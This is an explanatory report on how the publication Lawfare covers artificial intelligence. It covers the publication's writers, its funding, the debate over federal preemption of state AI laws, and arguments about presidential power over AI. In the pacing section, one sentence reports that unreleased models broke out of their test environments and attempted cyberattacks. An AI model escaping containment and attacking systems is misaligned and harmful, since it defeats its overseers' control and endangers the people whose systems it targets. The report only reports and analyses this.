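# Lawfare on artificial intelligence: its writers, its sections and its editorial stance

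## How Lawfare organises, funds and edits its AI coverage

Lawfare is an American non-profit publication on the law and policy of national security. It publishes new articles every weekday, along with podcasts, research papers and government documents, all free. Its contributors include law professors, practising lawyers, journalists, and current and former officials. By 2026 artificial intelligence had become one of its main subjects.

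Benjamin Wittes, Jack Goldsmith and Robert Chesney started Lawfare as a blog on 1 September 2010. Wittes, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is still editor in chief. Goldsmith is a law professor at Harvard, and Chesney is one at the University of Texas. In the first post, *Welcome to Lawfare*, Wittes (2010) defined the subject as the "nebulous zone" where actions to protect the nation meet the nation's laws. The name is an older term for the use of law as a weapon of conflict. Donald Trump and the people around him later used the word for the prosecutions of Trump, a usage unrelated to the site.

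Wittes (2025), in *The Situation*, his column for Lawfare, recalled that the founders had pictured a blog for the three of them, centred on counterterrorism, and that he "never imagined" the move into technology policy. But the extract of the founding post in Bunk's *Lawfare* already lists cybersecurity and biosecurity as subjects, alongside Guantánamo litigation and targeted killing. Lawfare first covered technology as a security problem that raised legal questions, and much of its AI coverage still takes that approach, focusing on whether the government may do something and under which statute.

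### How much of the site is about AI

Lawfare sorts its articles under twelve topics, none of which is AI. Most of the AI pieces appear under Cybersecurity & Tech, so that section's front page gives a rough measure of the AI coverage. A July 2026 copy of the page, *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech*, lists twelve items. Seven are centrally about AI, counting every episode of the site's AI podcast. The other five cover biomanufacturing data, undersea cables, the National Guard's powers against drones, the use of commercial location data in the Iran war, and the week's security news. Ten of the twelve items in an October copy are about AI. The other two are an article on a Ukrainian cyber unit and a guide to investigating leaked data on a small budget, which mentions AI only as a possible aid.

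Two lists of twelve are small samples, and one busy week of AI news could produce a difference of three items. Both lists date from 2026, so they cannot show how fast the share has grown. The closest thing to an earlier baseline is a list of topics Wittes gave in November 2024, which included AI as one of several commitments, alongside conflicts abroad, international alliances, domestic extremism and disinformation. Lawfare's "About" page still does not list AI among its coverage areas.

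The October list includes pieces on the Trump administration's system for licensing AI models, surveillance, foreign influence campaigns and citizens' assemblies. China comes up repeatedly. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, discusses distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September the Justice Department told the court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI that training on copyrighted text is fair use. But the US government calls it a "malicious attack" when Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models, and Klaassen argues that the government cannot hold both positions.

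Other Lawfare contributors approach the same problem differently. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict anything. Uren (2026) responded pessimistically in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* after Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest distillation attack yet known. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) is more hopeful about a related problem, resellers who illegally sell China access to the best American models, and thinks Washington already has the tools to go after them. The four pieces together do not show a single Lawfare position on Chinese access to American AI.

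The article on pacing, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026, written with Simon Goldstein), is bolder. Pacing means slowing the development of the most capable models. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for it in September, after unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Salib and Goldstein assume that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should seek a mutual slowdown and be ready to threaten to sharply restrict trade to get one.

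### Who writes it

Salib is one of more than sixty contributing editors listed on Lawfare's *Masthead* in July 2026. Most of them are academics, lawyers or former officials whose main job is elsewhere. Klaassen, Sokhansanj and Feldman are not on the masthead, which is common because much of the AI coverage comes from outside contributors, who either submit pieces or are asked by the editors to write them.

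Three people on the masthead matter most to this report. Alan Rozenshtein, the research director, is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who used to work in the Justice Department's National Security Division. Kevin Frazier, a senior editor, runs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law. Goldsmith, a founding editor, writes about presidential power. Frazier argues mostly about state and federal regulation, while the other two argue mostly about the executive branch.

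Lawfare also syndicates *Seriously Risky Business*, the cybersecurity newsletter in which Uren's piece appeared. One edition appeared on each of the two section pages. Both were about AI (one on Anthropic's "emotional intelligence", one on rogue systems), although the newsletter is nominally about hacking.

Frazier and Rozenshtein host the AI podcast, *Scaling Laws*, which Lawfare launched with the University of Texas School of Law. The title is a machine-learning term for how models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. In *Lawfare Presents*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025) promised quick episodes on the news and long interviews with "developers, regulators, and visionaries". The first episode came out just after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. R Street Institute's *Scaling Laws* page summarises the episode, whose guests were Adam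 Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former OpenAI board member. Later guests have included Hélène Landemore on public participation in AI governance and Matt Tokson on AI surveillance. The Tokson episode was recorded at Nebraska's law school as part of a "roadshow".

### The AI Research Program

Since the middle of 2026 Lawfare has been building something closer to a small think tank. This work began in October 2024, when *Announcing the Lawfare Research Initiative* (Rozenshtein and Wittes, 2024) introduced a research arm under Rozenshtein to publish longer papers, starting with technology policy. The AI Research Program, described as "new" in July 2026, is much more ambitious. The best descriptions of it are two job advertisements by the managing editor, Tyler McBrien.

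In *Come Work With Us*, McBrien (2026) advertised for an associate editor for AI and listed six research domains that extend well beyond national security law: governance and regulation, national security, the economy, the legal system, democratic institutions, and safety and catastrophic risk. The editor would also maintain two reference tools, *AI on the Docket* and a tracker for Section 230, the statute that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post.

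A month later, McBrien (2026) described the program's scale in *Program Assistant, Artificial Intelligence*. The program commissions about ten papers a year from outside authors. Visiting fellows stay for six months and a new one arrives every three months, so two are in residence at any time. The program holds an invitation-only workshop for 15 to 20 people three or four times a year, rotating between Washington, San Francisco, Austin and Minneapolis (Frazier's law school is in Austin and Rozenshtein's is in Minneapolis). It also gives briefings and "nonpartisan AI primers" to federal and state legislators and their staff.

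The program's briefings and workshops are harder for outsiders to judge than its articles, which anyone can read and check for fairness to the other side. The workshops run under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, and a briefing in a legislator's office may leave no public record. If the program comes to influence AI law, part of that influence will be out of public view, so who pays for the program matters more than it would for a blog.

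### The written rules

Lawfare publishes its standards for articles in its *Editorial Guidelines*. Every piece should have legal or policy analysis at its core and make a "snappy argument" while treating opposing views fairly. Most articles are 1,500 to 3,000 words long and use links instead of footnotes. The editors "almost never" run op-eds or pieces that sound like them, and they discourage sentences like "Congress must act."

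They may not enforce this strictly. According to the summary line above Goldstein and Salib's article, "The U.S. must therefore be prepared" to threaten China's trade, and the one above Klaassen's reads like an op-ed scolding Washington. Neither necessarily breaks the rules, since the guidelines call for an argument, as long as it is backed by analysis and considers opposing views. The ban on op-eds therefore limits how contributors argue but hardly restricts what they may conclude.

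The guidelines also cover the use of AI in producing articles. Lawfare rejects articles that generative AI has "primarily authored", but authors may use it for research and help with drafting. They need not disclose this, so readers cannot know how much of an article a model drafted. The rules are stricter for evidence. Linked sources generally cannot be AI-generated, and an author who wants to rely on AI output, such as an analysis of a very large dataset, must say so, explain the method and justify the choice. The editors prefer real photographs to AI images and label any AI images they use.

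A week after Trump's re-election, Wittes (2024) wrote in *The Situation* that Lawfare was not part of the "resistance" and would publish the best arguments for and against the new administration's policies, including arguments he disagreed with. He also said that Lawfare's idea of national security rests on the premise that the United States is at heart a liberal democracy under the rule of law. On this view, democratic backsliding and the erosion of independent institutions are themselves security threats, and protecting against them is part of Lawfare's job.

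Lawfare can hold Wittes's premise and still be non-partisan in the ordinary sense, because a president of either party could act against it. The premise is not neutral, though, and it bears on some AI questions much more than on others. People who all accept the rule of law disagree about whether Congress or the states should regulate AI developers. Whether a president may punish an AI company that refuses his terms, or use AI to get round the limits on his office, directly concerns what Wittes says Lawfare exists to protect.

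### Who pays

In the same column, Wittes wrote that Lawfare's money comes from foundations, companies, podcast advertising and individual donors. Readers supplied roughly 30 percent of the annual budget in 2024, and in September 2025 he reported that their share was growing. The site has no paywall, does not depend on website advertising and, in Wittes's words, has no "billionaire patron saint".

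Foundations have still been important funders. The Hewlett Foundation's cybersecurity initiative awarded Lawfare $1.05 million for general operations over three years from July 2021, according to the foundation's *Lawfare* grant page. Grantable's *Lawfare Institute* profile, which draws on tax filings, lists $4.6 million in grants from 18 grantmakers between 2018 and 2024. Hewlett gave $2.1 million of that, the Knight Foundation $745,000 and the Pritzker Military Foundation $505,000, together nearly three-quarters of the total. Lawfare also offers companies a sponsorship package on its support page but does not name the sponsors there, so the page does not show whether any of them are AI developers.

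Lawfare also doesn't disclose on that page, or in either job advertisement, who funds the AI Research Program, which briefs lawmakers on AI. The program assistant's duties include "funder-required documentation", so the program either has an outside funder or Lawfare expects it to have one. The Knight Foundation paid for the first expansion of the research arm in 2024, but that isn't evidence that it pays for the fellows and workshops of 2026.

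### The Tarbell fellowships

Some of Lawfare's AI writing has come through a fellowship run by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit launched in 2022 whose donors are known and controversial. The center places fellows in newsrooms to report on AI and pays their salaries. Frazier held one of its fellowships at Lawfare while teaching at St. Thomas University. In its notes to a podcast episode from that time, Lawfare introduced him as a Tarbell Fellow and as co-director of the Center for Law and AI Risk, which Salib now helps to run. Jakub Kraus was the second Tarbell fellow at Lawfare. His placement is listed on Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* fundraising page, and he was on Lawfare's masthead as Tarbell Fellow in July 2026.

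The objection to Tarbell is about its donors. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* named four: Open Philanthropy (the largest), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the EA Infrastructure Fund. All four have strong ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people think advanced AI could destroy humanity. The newspaper reviewed the 2025 fellows' work, found safety and regulation among their most frequent topics, and concluded that the donors were paying for stories that amplified their own fears.

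OpenAI had made a similar complaint in private. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published by Semafor, reports that a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about OpenAI's legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure after OpenAI pointed this out.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that a "strict firewall" separates the funding from the fellows' work, and that Tarbell never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, also denied any role in coverage decisions. Tani credited the fellows with scoops, some favourable to AI, but thought editors should hesitate before taking on journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view.

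The Examiner's evidence is thin because it counts topics without comparing them to what other AI reporters were writing, and safety and regulation were large AI stories for everyone in 2025. Crosson's reply doesn't address the possibility that the fellowship may attract people who already care about the donor's subject. The donor would then have no need to dictate angles, and a firewall wouldn't help. NBC's disclosure seems the right remedy for the narrower problem of a fellow covering a funder. Lawfare's editorial guidelines contain no rule on disclosing an author's outside funding.

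Neither article accused Lawfare, and its two Tarbell fellows don't fit the charge neatly. Kraus had worked at the Center for AI Policy before his fellowship, and according to Lawfare's *Jakub Kraus* page he is now an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety, the group behind a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But Frazier, who stayed on at Lawfare and now co-hosts its AI podcast, wants AI to spread faster. Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier* page says he studies how regulation can "accelerate AI adoption and diffusion", and Civitas Institute's *Kevin Frazier* page lists posts at the Abundance Institute and the libertarian Cato Institute. A later job is weak evidence of what either of them wrote as a fellow.

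## Whether Congress should override state AI laws

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. Lawfare's contributors have argued about it since June 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause a mass-casualty attack or $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

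In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) thought California's bill was vague, but they objected mainly because a state was writing it. Dean Ball was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. He and Rozenshtein doubted that California, with a $60 billion deficit and no access to classified intelligence, could staff a competent regulator. They also feared that states would set different rules for products that companies sell nationwide. Their most fundamental objection was that California's legislature could decide how much AI risk the whole country should accept, because most of the leading laboratories are in the state, even though most Americans have no vote there.

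Ball and Rozenshtein proposed preempting only "model-level" laws, which govern how developers build and release models. States would keep most of their power over particular uses of AI, such as hiring or customer service, and over harmful conduct that is illegal with or without AI. They conceded that these categories overlap and that even a carefully written federal statute would block some state laws on AI use.

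They did not insist that Congress replace the state laws with anything. They wrote that preemption would give the country time to debate, and that Congress's inaction on model safety might be a deliberate choice. They accepted that SB 1047 would be a good bet for someone convinced that catastrophe is near, but argued that a single state shouldn't place that bet for everyone.

### "1,000 AI Bills"

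State legislators kept writing AI bills after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, counted a thousand introduced in just over four months, the vast majority of them in the states. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, replied in Lawfare six months later that most of the bills would never pass and that the state laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers. Charlie Bullock writes for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation where Frazier once worked.

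Frazier and Thierer first argue that large companies can afford to comply with many sets of rules, while start-ups and open-source projects often can't. They quote Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who warned that a patchwork would "tamper innovation and deter competition" even as he signed his own state's AI law. They also discuss New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, which would have required an outside audit of each large developer every year. If several states copied it, a developer might need different auditors applying different tests in each state.

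They also repeat the point that one state could end up governing AI for the whole country, and add that slower American development would help China. The patchwork argument is their weakest, since they themselves report that legislators from more than 45 states were working together on a uniform law against algorithmic discrimination. States later converged on frontier safety too, with California, New York and Illinois passing transparency laws whose main provisions Bullock calls "substantially identical".

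Frazier and Thierer offered Congress two remedies. One was express preemption, in which Congress would set a national standard and state in the statute that it overrides state rules. They wanted few exceptions, such as rules on how local police and schools use AI. They cited as precedents the Copyright Act of 1976 and the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which voids state rules that prevent a company from offering telephone service.

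The second remedy was a "learning period" moratorium, an idea from Thierer's employer, R Street. Governments would add no new AI rules for a fixed time, but existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, would still apply. To support the idea, they cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on internet commerce, and a 2004 law that limited regulation of commercial human spaceflight.

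These precedents don't support a broad ban on state AI laws. The telecommunications law was part of a detailed federal scheme with its own regulator. The internet law covered one narrow kind of tax, and the spaceflight law restrained federal regulators, not states. A pause also may not make legislating easier. David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, told a Lawfare podcast that AI laws would become harder to pass as more people learned the details and joined the debate.

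### The reply from the states

Ten days after "1,000 AI Bills", Lawfare published what was in effect a reply, *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025), by Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI critic. By then a House budget bill contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Hester and Marcus objected that the ban would block state action without putting a federal standard in its place. The laws they listed as at risk included Colorado's AI law and twenty states' rules on deepfakes in election campaigns.

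An editor's note explains that they adapted the article from an open letter co-signed by legislators in six other states. The New York Senate's website carries a longer version, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, and only that version mentions Frazier and Thierer. It credits their article with "elements of truth" and then attacks it on several grounds:

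| Frazier and Thierer's claim | The legislators' reply | In Lawfare's version? |
|---|---|---|
| State rules would weaken the US against China | Both countries build similar models, so neither will win, and regulation won't change that | No |
| A patchwork would be costly | The costs are modest, and Frazier and Thierer never estimate them | No |
| One national framework is better than fifty | The real choice is between state law and almost no law | Partly: it criticises the lack of a federal standard but doesn't call the choice false |
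| The Constitution gives Congress the lead on interstate commerce | The Tenth Amendment reserves other powers to the states, and Frazier ignored states' rights | Partly: it makes the constitutional argument but not the accusation |

Lawfare's readers therefore got the legislators' case against the moratorium without their direct answer to the article that Lawfare had just published. The longer letter also ends with an appeal to readers to contact Congress, which Lawfare's version omits, possibly because its guidelines discourage such appeals. But the guidelines also call for authors to address opposing views, so they don't explain why the rebuttal is missing.

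The complaint about costs is fair, because Frazier and Thierer rely on warnings from Polis, an unnamed venture capital firm and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and give no estimate of their own. The legislators don't give one either. They call the cost trivial "for trillion dollar companies", which doesn't answer an argument about start-ups.

The states' rights argument is weaker. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states only powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government, and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Frazier and Thierer also left some room for the states by proposing exceptions for matters of local knowledge. The strongest reply to them is that without state laws there would have been almost no law on AI. They had written that the details of any federal rules were "secondary" to removing the states' powers, and the House bill removed those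 powers without setting any federal rules.

### The moratorium fails

The House passed the ban in May 2025. As Bullock recounts, its supporters then tried to save it in the Senate. They renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five and exempted general laws that do not single out AI. They also offered states new federal broadband money in return for accepting the pause. But in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

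Frazier returned to the question in September with a more modest plan. *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025) includes a draft bill, the UNITE-AI Act, that would bar states from regulating the development and distribution of AI models for three years. States could apply for waivers, and they would keep their authority over how people use AI in places such as schools, hospitals and police departments.

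He also wanted states to run their laws as real experiments, each with a stated aim, measurable results and an expiry date. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would collect the findings. He argued that one state's experiment should not affect people in other states, but that AI training makes such effects hard to avoid. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standards and others to looser ones, but an AI lab doesn't train a separate frontier model for each state.

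That argument works well against laws that dictate how companies train their models, but it is much weaker against laws that make them publish their safety practices, because a company can publish a document without changing its model. Frazier's plan would also stop the states first and bring in federal rules later, which is the order the legislators had objected to. A note in his draft says Congress may revisit the ban once it has a comprehensive federal regime in place.

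In November Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, and President Trump called for "one Federal Standard". Jung (2026) writes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Trump issued an executive order for a national AI framework a month later.

Bullock's *AI Federalism* answered both the failed moratorium and the new attempt by arguing that, with airlines and electricity, Congress worked out what it wanted to regulate before it displaced the states. Congress deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978 and stopped the states from regulating them, but it left alone state laws on pilot licences and on airlines' liability for damaged luggage. Electricity came into homes in the 1880s, when nobody could have known how to divide authority over the power industry. States took over most of the industry's regulation from 1907, and Congress claimed authority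 over interstate wholesale power in 1935.

He concluded that preemption should cover roughly the same ground as the federal rules that accompany it. He accepted that early rules can lock a technology into a bad path, which is the best argument for acting first, but he considered the danger from existing state laws speculative. Some supporters of preemption had already moved closer to his position. Ball, for example, was by then proposing a mandatory federal transparency law in exchange for preemption, whereas in 2024 he and Rozenshtein had proposed preemption without any federal rules in return.

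### The Great American AI Act

The first serious attempt at such an exchange came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, now accepted federal rules for frontier models, and Trahan accepted three years of preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought that passing it as written would do more harm than good.

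Bullock argues for the federal half because AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, the government may have to regulate it heavily, and he thinks only the federal government has the money, the expertise and the constitutional role to do that. A competent regulator takes years to build, so he wants Congress to start before the need is urgent. He wrote shortly after the administration had used export controls to force an Anthropic model off the market, and he took the episode as proof that officials were improvising.

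The draft would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body now inside NIST, and make it close to a regulator. Some critics thought this would add little, since California, New York and Illinois already had laws on frontier AI safety. Bullock pointed to audits in reply. Illinois requires large developers to hire outside auditors, but the developers choose and pay them, and the law says only that auditors must be competent and follow accepted practice. Bullock argued that auditors will therefore compete to cause their clients the least trouble. CAISI could license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licences.

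He made the same argument about transparency. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that Bullock describes as "barebones", and the state can't realistically demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

In 2024, Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California could regulate frontier AI. Bullock has similar doubts about Illinois, but he sees the states' weakness as a reason to build a federal regulator, which Congress could fund without preempting any state laws. The draft combines the two because Obernolte wanted preemption and Trahan wanted oversight.

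Bullock saw problems in the federal half too. The draft protects employees who report a breach of federal law but not those who report a serious danger that is legal. A company might not have to fix safeguards that an auditor finds inadequate. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest in AI safety. Bullock still thought the legal powers were worth having, in case a later official or a frightening incident created the will to use them.

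### The words "specifically regulating"

The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempts generally applicable laws and, less clearly, "post-deployment activities". Some commentators thought the draft would remove only the three state frontier safety laws and future ones like them. Bullock would accept that because federal audits and transparency rules would replace the state ones, but he doubted that courts would read the wording so narrowly.

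No existing preemption statute uses the phrase, so he compared it with wording that courts have already interpreted. The federal law on spam email preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a court looks at the text of the state law. "Specifically" is looser and could lead a court to consider what a law does in practice.

In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain meat. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court found that the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. On the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots would count as a law on development if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

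Bullock was almost certain that the draft would preempt both Colorado's rewritten AI law and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He was less sure that it would preempt Idaho's child-safety rules for chatbots. He worried even more about laws that states hadn't yet written but would want in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as models grew more capable.

His reading is plausible but not certain. He admits that the statutes in his main comparisons were worded more broadly, and the exemption for post-deployment activities could save more laws than he expects. But the general problem, which Ball and Rozenshtein conceded in 2024, is that rules on use overlap with rules on models. Frazier's UNITE-AI draft explicitly resolves this against the states by denying protection to any state law that "effectively" regulates AI development.

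Bullock also feared that Congress would lock in the 2026 framework "indefinitely". That concern applies less to a ban that expires after three years, unless Congress renews it.

### What happened to the bill

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes a uniform national standard for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk". That sounds much closer to the narrow exchange Bullock wanted.

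Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, described other problems with the new bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It objected that preemption would start at once, while the new system of auditors would take years to set up. ARI also warned that the bill was loosely drafted and might still override laws that protect patients and consumers, and that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill also dropped the three-year limit, making the preemption permanent. Bullock's fear of locking in an inadequate framework therefore fits this version better than the one he was writing about.

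The bill has moved slowly. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reported in Broadband Breakfast's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### Liability, free speech and cheap compliance

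Ball and Rozenshtein also wanted to limit states' power to hold developers liable for what users do with their models. Courts would presume that the user is responsible, but a claimant could try to rebut this. They compared AI with early cars, arguing that early liability might have stopped carmakers from building them at all. People can now tell a driver's mistake from a failed brake, but nobody yet has equally clear standards for a faulty model. Hester and Marcus counted the loss of state liability laws among the moratorium's harms. Bullock thinks the threat of a lawsuit is the only thing in Illinois that would deter a company from hiring a lenient auditor.

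One constitutional objection would apply to both federal and state rules. According to Texas Law's summary of "Who Writes the AI Constitution?", a Lawfare article by Frazier and Nicolas McMullan, they argue that the documents in which companies set out their models' values contain speech protected by the First Amendment. If they are right, a law dictating what those documents say would be open to challenge. Their argument applies less directly to a rule requiring companies to report accidents, since an incident report states facts rather than values.

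The third argument is more hopeful. In "Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI", Cullen O'Keefe and Frazier argue that progress in AI can make AI regulation cheaper to comply with, so safety rules would hinder innovation less. Their argument is in tension with "1,000 AI Bills", because if software can handle most of the paperwork, fifty sets of reporting rules are much less of a threat to a start-up. Such software would not help where states have conflicting rules about training and a company can't build one model that satisfies both.

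### Kevin Frazier's posts and views

Frazier has written on more sides of this debate than anyone else at Lawfare. He worked for Oregon's governor and for Google, Verily and Cloudflare before training as a lawyer. He then clerked for the chief justice of Montana, taught law at St. Thomas University and was a research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. He now works at the University of Texas and at Lawfare, where he was previously a Tarbell fellow.

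It is less clear whether he still holds his think-tank posts. Cato Institute (2026) announced in February that he had joined as an adjunct research fellow and said he was also a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute. Civitas Institute still listed both posts in May. His current Texas biography mentions neither, though that may only be an omission.

It does mention another outside role, which readers of Frazier's article on AI constitutions would want to know about. He founded the Working Group on AI Constitutionalism, a group of scholars that helps laboratories "such as Anthropic" fit their internal governance to their missions.

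Lawfare's disclosure of his affiliations has varied. The note under "1,000 AI Bills" lists only his positions at Texas and Lawfare. He joined Cato nine months later, so the note could not have mentioned it. Whether it should have mentioned Abundance depends on when he started there. The March 2026 notes to a *Scaling Laws* episode, as carried by Audible, list his Abundance position.

It is hard to say whether Frazier has changed his mind since 2024. His affiliations have moved from AI safety groups towards free-market ones, but when the Lawfare podcast covered state and federal AI rules during his Tarbell fellowship, he was the host, questioning Ball, Rozenshtein and Rubenstein. His shift within 2025 is clearer. In May he wanted few exceptions to preemption, but by September he wanted to leave most rules on AI use to the states and offer them waivers for the rest. He also praised California's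 SB 53 for requiring regular reviews of its definitions. "Kicking the Tires", which he has since written with Ball for Lawfare, proposes a voluntary way to vet frontier models before release.

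## How far presidents may use AI and control AI companies

Preemption would leave most AI policy to the federal government. Rozenshtein, who argued for it in 2024, has since warned at length about what a president could do with AI. He studies executive power and the regulation of new technology. He says his time at the Justice Department taught him how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern. Offices kept information to themselves, he said, and civil servants had great freedom because nobody could supervise millions of them.

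### The "unitary artificial executive"

The unitary executive theory holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to direct and dismiss everyone who uses it. The Supreme Court has moved towards the theory, but no president has been able to put it fully into practice. Harry Truman joked that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture that Lawfare published in October 2025, Rozenshtein (2025) argued that AI could remove this practical limit on presidents.

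Rozenshtein describes five mechanisms, four of which widen what a president can do. One is emergency power. Courts usually defer to a president who declares an emergency, and Rozenshtein thinks the main limit on this power was that emergencies ended. If adversaries can use AI to attack power grids and banks constantly, the emergency may become permanent, and so may the surveillance set up to meet it.

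He calls another mechanism perfect enforcement. Congress writes harsh penalties expecting officials to pursue only serious cases, but an AI system could flag every visa overstay in the country. A president could defend pursuing them all as carrying out the law, and might even claim the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully requires it.

The third mechanism, information dominance, relies on the rule that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. Rozenshtein imagines a White House that answers a scandal with millions of messages, each tailored to its reader. The fourth is what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box", in which official secrecy surrounds AI that even its designers cannot fully explain. In Rozenshtein's example, a military AI detects an intrusion into the electricity grid and disables foreign air defences within minutes,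 before the president hears about it at breakfast.

The last mechanism gives the president control over the executive branch itself. Developers could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and agencies could check every memo against it. "TrumpGPT", as Rozenshtein calls it, would produce a position on wetlands permits even if Trump had never thought about them. Staff would periodically show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model.

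He thinks existing law permits all of this, and his case is strongest for the last mechanism, because federal employees have little legal privacy in their work messages. His case is weaker on enforcement, because even if an algorithm finds every visa overstay, the government needs officers and judges to act on the results, so somebody would still have to choose which cases to pursue. In his propaganda scenario, the White House also persuades social media companies to bury news of court rulings. Officials may try to persuade companies, but the Supreme Court held in 2024 that they may not coerce them into suppressing speech.

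Rozenshtein was more confident about the problem than about how to solve it. He suggested that Congress could require its approval before agencies deploy powerful systems, and make emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days. He also proposed an inspector general for AI and "law-following AI", meaning systems that refuse unlawful orders. But a president can veto limits on his own power, and secrecy rules can keep inspectors from seeing the systems. Rozenshtein's most basic suggestion was to reconsider the unitary executive theory, because slow and independent-minded officials may help prevent tyranny. He still wanted the government to use AI, which he expected to make its services faster and less biased.

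### Goldsmith's questions

Goldsmith contributes to Lawfare's AI coverage mostly as a founder and questioner, and much of his current writing appears in his newsletter, *Executive Functions*. He invited Rozenshtein to his seminar and then interviewed him for the newsletter in December 2025. Goldsmith agreed in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that better communications have long made presidents more powerful, and he expected AI to help the White House get information from agencies and give them orders.

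Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn what a president wants. His example was an American attack on an alleged drug boat, in which a commander carried out a second strike that Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein thought Trump would "absolutely" have taken the second strike, but conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would help least with such prominent decisions. The example supports Goldsmith's doubt, because Trump's statement contradicted an informed guess about what he wanted, and it is unclear which a model should have learned from.

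Rozenshtein's general answer was that the model only had to follow the president's wishes better than the officials who decide now. Goldsmith replied that officials also learn things from deliberation that the president did not know, so a sensible president might train separate models on the judgement of trusted cabinet secretaries. Rozenshtein accepted this, but thought it would still strengthen the president.

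Goldsmith also asked why stronger control would be bad, since voters elect the president, not the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein compared this to asking whether one likes dictatorship, and Goldsmith objected that an elected president whose AI obeys the law is not a dictator. Rozenshtein answered that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably obey the law. He accepted that the rest of their disagreement was about the unitary executive and democracy, not AI.

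Under this questioning, Rozenshtein settled on a smaller claim, that making a president even 10 percent more powerful would matter a great deal. Goldsmith called that "much more defensible" but doubted that the government was competent to build such systems within three to five years. Rozenshtein's best example was asylum, where the government could score every application with one model and each president could adjust how many it approves.

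He was also more cautious in describing how DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, had used AI. In the lecture he had called its use of a Meta model on federal employees' emails "real, not hypothetical", but he told Goldsmith that he didn't know how far DOGE had got.

### An adviser for the president and a veto for Congress

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, Jason DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer then studying at Harvard, replied to Rozenshtein that the bigger change would come from sending information up to the president, not from sending the president's views down. He imagines one system in the Oval Office that draws on separate AI agents for defence, diplomacy and other subjects. Kennedy could have consulted such a system during the Cuban missile crisis.

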